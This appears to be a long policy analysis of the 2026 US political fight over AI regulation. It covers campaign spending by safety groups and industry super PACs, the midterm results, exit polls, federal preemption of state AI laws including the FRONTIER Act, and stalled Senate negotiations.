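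3. The messages ask the officials to support legislation that prohibits superintelligence. ControlAI has its own draft for offices that want one.

The letters give members of Congress a reason to care about the arguments their aides hear in the briefing. But the numbers are less impressive than they look. ControlAI also describes the first figure as more than 100 members and staff, most of whom could be staff. If every message went to Congress, each of its 535 members would have received about 364, and 65,000 people could have sent them all by each writing to two senators and a representative. Casar, the most prominent convert in the House, attributes his fear of extinction to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

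Protos reported that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week to look after about a dozen flagship campuses each, with the aim of walkouts at more than 100 colleges. At that ratio, covering 100 colleges would take nine organisers and cost $18,000 a week. The seven-figure campaign that Irreplaceable launched in late November is much bigger. Protos found no donors named on the group's public pages.

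The Future of Life Institute asks for less in its advertising than in the petition to prohibit superintelligence that it organised a few months earlier. Its advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", cost $8 million, according to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026). The Institute put an initial six- or seven-figure sum into each of several states, including Iowa and Michigan. One advertisement is about whether children will still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates. Another praises the hands that built America and ends with the words "regulate AI". The Institute evidently expected regulation to appeal to more viewers than prohibition.

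### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. At the end of June, Axios reported, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic's first gift was therefore at most a quarter of the money raised by then. With the second gift, the total was at least $100 million, and Anthropic had supplied no more than 40% of it.

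Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Several of his employees together gave another $2.15 million in one quarter (Hindustan Times, *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*).

Anthropic (2026) says that its $40 million pays only for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use it to influence any election. The company wants governments to check developers' safety claims, fine developers that break the rules, and have some way to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. It also wants compulsory testing, independent evaluators and tighter controls on chip exports.

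The restriction on election spending probably matters less than it seems. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and wants to spend 40% of its budget, or $8 million, on elections. If Anthropic gives it another $20 million, 40% of the budget becomes $16 million. The group can take all of that from the other donors' money, so its election spending doubles while Anthropic keeps its promise.

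Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hinder its competitors, and call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about models that he keeps improving. Amodei and the company reply that their concern about safety is sincere, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

Supporters of a ban have a more basic reason to be uneasy about Anthropic's money, because they want the company to stop its main work. A group that depended on Anthropic for its budget would find that demand awkward to make. Anthropic's proposals would let a government block a model's release, but the company could go on training the next one. Anthropic also says it wants to keep America in the lead, which a halt would put at risk.

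Casar, who sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, has urged all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires, according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. He was talking about Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, but his rule would presumably cover Amodei too. Candidates can return donations, but the rule would be hard to follow in full because super PACs can run advertisements without their permission.

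Anthropic's best defence of its donations is that someone had to fund the effort. When it made its first gift, it said there were few organised efforts to mobilise people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to the other side. At the time, Leading the Future claimed to have $70 million in hand, and Public First Action had disclosed no money beyond Anthropic's $20 million. If the movement had refused all company money, it would have entered the midterms with much less.

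### Whether donors shape the demands

There is little direct evidence that donors have changed what AI safety groups ask for. Public First's early advertisements praised Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for supporting export controls, which Anthropic also supports, but a company would naturally fund a group that already agreed with it. Blackburn cosponsored the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill in March, a month after Public First Action announced its advertisements for her. The group had picked her because she already wanted to rein in the industry, so the timing is not proof that the advertisements influenced her.

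According to Protos, a strategist works for both Irreplaceable and the Center for AI Safety, which is the best-documented link between the two camps. Irreplaceable doesn't name its funders, so outsiders can't check whether the two organisations also share donors, or whether a donor had any say in the demand for a freeze.

On the industry's side, the venture capitalist Ron Conway has supported groups with rather different messages. He helped fund Leading the Future and also pays for Project Blueprint, which aims to repair relations between Democrats and the tech industry and promotes "sensible" oversight, according to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times. The Lever, an investigative outlet quoted by Truthout, found that AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors had given unusually large support to the members of the House Democrats' commission on AI, and thought the spending was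 meant to shape the party's policy. Ted Lieu, a member of the commission, opposes a slowdown, but the donations may not explain his position, because donors also support politicians who already share their views.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that built up a huge fund, punished candidates who favoured rules the industry opposed, and rewarded allies in both parties (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

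The network's Democratic arm is Think Big and its Republican arm is American Mission. The network also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, to run issue advertisements for the industry's legislative agenda, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The offshoot doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, each gave the network $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. HR NEWS reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee's election filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly.

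Leading the Future's spending is not fully transparent either. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

Leading the Future's biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and ran for a House seat in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of the $50.7 million he counted for both networks in all the primaries.

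Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had kept one supporter of regulation out of Congress and helped another get in. The victory may still have frightened other candidates, but it also angered people the network needed. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million and told colleagues that the super PAC had become a distraction. In October, Conway said he would not donate again, and even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

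Both networks mostly avoided close general elections. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested ones. According to the New York Times, as quoted by Truthout, they had spent $52.6 million in safe seats. Spending there can make sense because the primary often decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the whole campaign:

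| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Won | 41, with two races still to call | 10 |

Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, has a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, partly because it covers only House and Senate races. It excludes, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida.

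Leading the Future's better record owes a lot to its choice of races, since many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Supporting a winner also does not guarantee their vote on AI policy. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails".

These sums are small beside some other political spending by tech billionaires. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, AI executives at a White House meeting in September had together given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and other projects linked to him. Trump can veto any bill, so these donations may matter more than the fight over Bores's seat.

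### The races in November

The largest AI-related expenditure in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. NDTV Profit reports a figure of more than $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

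The table lists some of the contests in which AI groups spent money. The figures come from Stan, UA.News (*Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*) and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Guardrails Alliance is another group that wants stronger safeguards.

| Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, House, New York (primary) | About $15 million for, more than $8.1 million against | Lost |
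| Valerie Foushee, House, North Carolina (primary) | More than $1.6 million for, from Public First | Won |
| Scott Wiener, House, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Darline Graham, Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for, from committees linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, House, Montana | $590,428 for, from Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance spent against him | Lost |
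| Jimmy Gomez, House, California | Guardrails Alliance spent against him, and $300,000 for his opponent | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, House, Florida | More than $300,000 for, from Leading the Future, in the primaries | Won |

Guardrails Alliance spent a combined total of more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint. But a win or loss doesn't show that the money decided the race. Graham was running in a very bad year for Republicans, and the advertisements may have had little effect on her result.

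Three of the Democrats who won have different plans for AI. Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator, wants federal safety requirements, independently verified standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers. His broader plan, as Crowell & Moring describes it, would also revive the US Digital Service to advise federal agencies. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, set up an independent safety agency and make companies report breaches. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, wants a pause on AI development.

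Voters did not choose among these three positions, because the candidates ran against Republicans in different places. In Michigan's Senate race, the Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, had also said that AI development must slow down. The results therefore don't show that voters rejected a ban by electing Wiener in California or endorsed one by electing El-Sayed. Public First also had successes in both parties, including the re-election of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

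The results may have changed what members of Congress fear. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members to be "much more frightened" of angering voters over AI than of pro-AI spending, according to the syndicated article on NDTV Profit. Leading the Future can still use the access it has bought to block or weaken bills, which takes fewer allies than passing them. It says it will spend again in 2028.

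### What the exit polls measured

According to Crowell & Moring, one exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, identify it as an NBC News poll in which 23% answered "crucial" and 33% answered "major", but they say the question was only about data centres. If they are right, the poll is even weaker evidence of what voters want done with frontier models.

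CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not their most important issue. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

The findings are compatible. Voters can sometimes call several issues "major" in an exit poll, but may have to pick one when asked what drove their vote. A voter who was mainly angry about prices could honestly have given both answers. Buchanan's party had reason to play down an issue on which it did badly, but the Democratic analyst David Shor had found something similar in September. He ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade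 Reaches Farther*.

Neither exit-poll figure measures support for a ban. Voters who called AI a crucial factor might have wanted a ban, safety tests, lower electricity bills or even faster data-centre construction, though probably few wanted the last. In the NBC poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. On the same day, local voters limited data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

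Most people who oppose a data centre are not thinking about superintelligence. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having one in their community, and the researchers asked people to explain why in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One person in that group wanted AI to be "better regulated" and proven safe before large-scale deployment, which sounds more like the regulation camp's position than a call for a permanent ban.

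A town that blocks a data centre also does little to prevent superintelligence, because the developer can build in another state.

Voters seemed to want Congress to act on AI. In an NBC poll, two-thirds said AI will do society more harm than good. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, but it is unclear what form that will take.

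Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and he may be right. For now, though, Congress could address most of the complaints in the August survey by limiting the noise, water use and power costs of data centres, without stopping companies from training frontier models.

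## The bargain over state AI laws

Leading the Future and its industry donors want Congress to create a single national rulebook for AI. Safety groups want binding federal standards, and they may need votes from members who dislike state regulation. The two sides could therefore trade, with companies accepting federal audits and tests and safety groups accepting preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

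Safety groups have something to trade because the states acted first. Without state laws, frontier developers would have little reason to make concessions in exchange for relief. California, New York and Illinois have all passed safety laws for these developers. Illinois lawmakers passed theirs shortly before two members of the House proposed a federal replacement in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

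Supporters of preemption want to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, put it in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, fears that contradictory requirements could force companies to make separate products for different states or leave some states altogether. Opponents answer that this hasn't happened. They seem right about frontier safety so far, because the June proposal appears to borrow from all three state laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), which would be hard to do if those laws clashed. But more states could still pass conflicting laws.

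### What preemption can mean

People use "preemption" for arrangements that would leave states with very different powers. Suppose a federal law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit every six months, and one state already requires an audit every three months and also bans chatbots that flirt with children.

| Arrangement | How often the developer faces an audit in that state | The state's chatbot ban |
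|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules | Never | Suspended |
| Full preemption | Every six months | Overridden |
| Preemption limited to frontier safety | Every six months | Still in force |
| Federal floor | Every three months | Still in force |

Critics call the middle two arrangements a federal ceiling, because no state can go above the national standard on the subjects they cover. Any of the four can have an expiry date, or sunset. Opponents of a three-year preemption often call it a moratorium, which is accurate for the states but omits any federal rules that come with it.

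### Two failures in Congress and an executive order

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Late in the year, supporters of preemption tried again and failed to pass it through the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year.

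The 99–1 vote shows how unpopular a moratorium was when it offered nothing in return. A senator could have opposed it to protect children, to defend states' rights or to get federal standards first. The vote doesn't show how many of the 99 would reject preemption that came with strong national rules.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the White House science office to recommend legislation that would override state laws in conflict with his AI policy (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026). The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and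 attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected. By June, Broadband Breakfast was reporting that the administration's push had stalled in the courts.

A state that can do without the money can keep its law, so the industry still needed Congress to pass one. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, apparently the recommendation requested in the December order. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, hoped Congress would send the president a bill that year. But the framework exposed disagreements among Republicans over copyright, data centres and children, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors, while others preferred lighter rules on transparency and parental controls. These disagreements make broad preemption harder, because supporters of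 a bill that overrides more state laws have to agree on more subjects.

### The June 2026 draft

The first detailed offer of a trade came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party supported it. The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits twice a year.

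In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. The preemption and the federal transparency and audit requirements would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

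*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sorts state laws into three groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could help enforce the national version. It would preempt a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video. It would preserve product liability claims and state laws on deployment, civil rights, privacy and the workplace.

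Roll Call found nothing in the draft to distinguish "federalize" from the harsher-sounding "preempt". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that they would survive. Trahan's explanation suggests that the laws' requirements would survive in a federal version, but states could no longer strengthen them.

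### Who opposed the draft

More than 130 groups signed a letter, organised by the progressive group Demand Progress, asking congressional leaders to reject the draft AI preemption bill. The signers included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Center for Biological Diversity. According to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, they argued that states were the only enforcers protecting the public from AI, and that the few state laws in force were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". They said the draft would freeze the states' work for three years just when the technology was moving fastest.

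Demand Progress overstated part of its case. Its adviser Colin McGlynn said the draft bill would stop state laws that protect people from pornographic deepfakes, automated decisions about health and jobs, and chatbots that push minors towards suicide. Most laws on these subjects deal with how companies offer AI products and how people use them, which the draft left to the states. His warning is more plausible for a law that sets rules for how developers train models not to encourage suicide, because a company could argue that such a law regulates development.

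Unions had a simpler objection. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, said that restricting states that protect working people is "not acceptable", whatever else a bill contains. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reported that the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) says state leaders fear losing their ability to limit AI's worst effects.

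Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn a floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. A national standard, he said, "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Under that test, he could accept preemption in exchange for strong enough federal rules.

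The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft the day it came out. They said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be a basis for productive talks. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, later said the statement gave the commission's position, not that of the party's leadership. He said he shared Trahan's urgency but thought a bill first needed the agreement of members and organisations.

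Industry groups were more supportive of the draft. Hendrix lists two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among its supporters. The trade group NetChoice generally supported the effort but wanted changes to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime". Republican leaders did not promise to accept strict rules in exchange for preemption. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted preemption but intended to get AI legislation from the Energy and Commerce Committee instead of from Obernolte. The White House had been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

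### How the draft became the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a reworked part of the June draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with the same four colleagues (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The June date sometimes given for the Act is the date of the draft. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), most of the rest of the draft went into eleven other bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce, Scalise's preferred committee, and to Science (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

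The new bill's preemption covers fewer subjects. Under Section 9 of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

1. Disclosing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.
2. Undergoing outside audits of those risks, or obtaining approval connected with them.
3. Reporting safety and security incidents.

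States could still protect minors, set rules for their own use of AI, regulate users and the companies that deploy AI, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. They could again require developers to publish summaries of their training data, as long as the summaries had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

But Section 9 has no expiry date. The June draft would have restricted the states on many subjects for three years, while the FRONTIER Act would restrict them on a few subjects until Congress changed the law. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could give up more under the FRONTIER Act.

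The word "new" is also ambiguous. King takes it to mean that federal law would override new state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Section 9 is aimed at existing statutes, such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The summary's reading fits the text better, because Section 9 stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. A court would probably have to settle the question.

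If the bill overrides existing state laws, there could be a gap before federal rules replace them. Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and preemption took effect at once. Large developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish their federal safety plans. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing the independent assessors who examine the very largest developers. Those developers would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire an assessor. If everyone used the full time allowed, the first assessor might not start work until the middle of 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

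The bill leaves another gap in incident reporting. Developers would have to report incidents to the federal government only if they involve frontier models, but the ban on state reporting rules covers incidents involving any "AI model". A state apparently could not require the developer of a smaller model to report its theft.

States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. Their attorneys general could receive safety reports and sue developers that broke the law. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority and suspend the state's case. An administration friendly to the industry could sue first and settle cheaply, which weakens the promise from Trahan's office that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

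### Who was willing to bargain

The narrower preemption won over some critics of the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called that draft "net-negative as written". He called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted fixes. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. AVERI and Secure AI Now also praised it, with reservations, in *What They're Saying*, a document from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

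Encode praised the FRONTIER Act but may not have accepted the deal. In September, it signed the letter to Senate leaders whose minimum requirements included a federal floor. The bill does not meet that requirement, because a state could not demand stricter audits or faster incident reports. Encode may have seen the bill as a promising draft to improve, or it may have hardened its position over the summer.

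No group whose main demand is a ban or a pause appears in the praise collected in Trahan's press release, or among the seven signers that Demand Progress named when it announced the June letter. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, because a sponsor's press release leaves out critics and the June letter had more than 120 other signers. Their wider positions are better evidence. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI's Malo Bourgon both signed the September letter. PauseAI wants California to act even if nobody else does, so it has an obvious reason to protect state powers.

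The June draft would have blocked California from pausing AI training, because an order to stop training regulates how developers build models. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop California from requiring a licence to train a model if the purpose was to limit catastrophic risk. But it does not clearly stop the state from prohibiting training above a certain level, since a flat prohibition involves no disclosure, audit, approval or incident report. California might therefore be able to shut down a frontier developer's training even though it could not inspect the developer. This gap is probably a drafting accident, and a court could still find that a state pause conflicts with the federal scheme. Even so, groups that want a prohibition would lose less under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft.

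### Trahan's November revision

After Democrats won the House, Trahan began rewriting the bill again. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would override only state laws less stringent than the bill. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

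Overriding only the state laws that are weaker than the federal standard would, in effect, create a federal floor. A company that meets the federal standard will usually satisfy a weaker state law too, so overriding that law only saves some duplicate paperwork. The company would still have to follow any stricter law that California passed, so the industry would get almost none of what it wanted from the original trade.

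Even this version would need careful drafting. If a state required more frequent audits than the federal law but gave companies longer to report incidents, a court could not easily decide whether the state law was stricter overall. Congress could avoid the problem by telling courts to compare state and federal requirements one at a time.

The Senate negotiators had taken the opposite approach in September. The draft that Stan described would override state AI laws, and the change from the June draft to the FRONTIER Act shows that the number of laws overridden matters a great deal.

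### A bargaining example

A simplified example shows which of these trades could attract support. Federal rules can be strong, with compulsory audits and a power to block dangerous models, or weak, requiring little more than published safety plans. They can also either let states pass stricter laws (a floor) or forbid them from doing so (a ceiling). This gives four packages to compare with passing no new law.

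The rankings below are inferences from public statements, not positions that any organisation has declared.

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation group | Strong floor | Strong ceiling | Weak floor | No new law | Weak ceiling |
| Prohibition group | Strong floor | No new law | Strong ceiling | Weak floor | Weak ceiling |
| Labour group | Strong floor | Weak floor | No new law | Strong ceiling | Weak ceiling |
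| AI company | Weak ceiling | Strong ceiling | No new law | Weak floor | Strong floor |

The regulation group resembles Encode and AVERI, which were willing to work on a bill that limited state powers. The prohibition group would tolerate strong rules that leave states free to go further, but fears that weak ones would let Congress claim to have dealt with AI. The labour group, like Shuler, refuses any preemption. The AI company resembles the members of the trade associations that supported the June draft despite its audits. Anthropic, which asks for compulsory testing, might rank the strong ceiling first.

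If a group accepts every package that it prefers to no new law, these are the deals that any two could make:

| Pair | Packages both would accept |
|---|---|
| Regulation and prohibition groups | Strong floor |
| Regulation and labour groups | Strong floor, weak floor |
| Regulation group and AI company | Strong ceiling |
| Prohibition and labour groups | Strong floor |
| Prohibition group and AI company | None |
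| Labour group and AI company | None |

The only deal open to the company is with the regulation group, for strong rules with preemption. The FRONTIER Act was roughly an attempt at this deal, at least on frontier safety. But the deal would end the regulation group's agreement with the other two advocacy groups. All three groups' first choice is a strong floor, which is the company's last choice, so a strong floor has to pass without the industry's help.

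The deal with the company is also fragile. A regulation group that doubts the government will enforce strong rules would rank the strong ceiling below "no new law", leaving the company without a partner. Carson, who called preemption "a generational mistake", may already be close to this position. But each further state law would leave the company worse off if Congress passes nothing, so the company should be more willing to accept stricter federal rules in exchange for a ceiling.

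All three advocacy groups rank the weak ceiling last, and the 2025 moratorium would have been even worse because it came with no federal safety rules. Its opponents needed to agree only that it was worse than leaving the states alone. A union could oppose it to protect a workplace law, parents to protect a chatbot law, and PauseAI to preserve the chance of a Californian pause, without supporting one another's laws. A federal bill would make them choose what should replace state laws and decide whether a stronger federal standard is worth giving up some of those laws. A group's preference for a ban or for regulation doesn't settle that second question, so Encode and the AFL-CIO could disagree over a trade even though neither campaigns mainly for a ban.

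## How the votes in Congress add up

The AI bill with the best chance of passing in 2026 was a Senate draft that two Republicans, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster. At the end of September, the senators still had not introduced the bill.

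### The Senate talks

The three senators were close to proposing a bill in July, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the law to make companies publicly disclose the risks of their systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. The company says elsewhere that governments should be able to slow or block a catastrophic model, so it may have objected more to the form of this power than to the idea.

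Klobuchar promised that she and Thune would advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess, MLex reported. On 10 September, Gold wrote that senators might introduce it the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, Gold reported that they disagreed about how far to go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, had aired her concerns on X. She opposes a light-touch approach and overriding state laws with a federal standard that is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

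OpenAI was the draft's strongest supporter outside Congress. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks might let the industry police itself.

The negotiators were also still arguing over basic terms. One proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Thune called the bill the "right approach", but said he would have to see "if it gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, who was reviewing the bill, thought too much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, according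 to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the parties had not agreed on the bill, so the committee could consider it only in the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

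### Bills that one senator could stop

Other senators tried unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if nobody objects. On 16 September, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy used it for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a kill switch controlled by their developers. He had said that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

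Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement was too open-ended and could cover search engines and medical software. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Cruz later blocked the AI Safety Board bill, which included a 45-day review of new models. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz blocked it even though Warner had distanced himself from the prohibition camp two weeks earlier, telling Reuters that he was not a "doomer" and that talk of human extinction was "over the top".

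One objection is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for a bill. Counting their votes would require party leaders to give the bill floor time, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal requested for their testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the House, 107 Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). But Johnson had said that AI legislation could not be rushed, and the House was about to leave until after the midterms (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

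### What explains the failures

| Failure | Reported causes |
|---|---|
| Senate draft, July | Industry: Anthropic's objections to its terms |
| Senate draft, September | Disagreement over how far to go, including preemption; Trump's opposition; the calendar; scepticism from Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Paul's objection that it was too broad |
| Request for House votes | House leadership and the calendar |
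| AI Safety Board bill | Cruz's objection |

The president was probably the main reason no bill passed. He suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and Johnson has "largely deferred to the White House", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Leadership explains less in the Senate, where Thune was trying to write a bill. The calendar explains why nothing passed in September, but not why senators who were close to a deal in July still didn't have one two months later.

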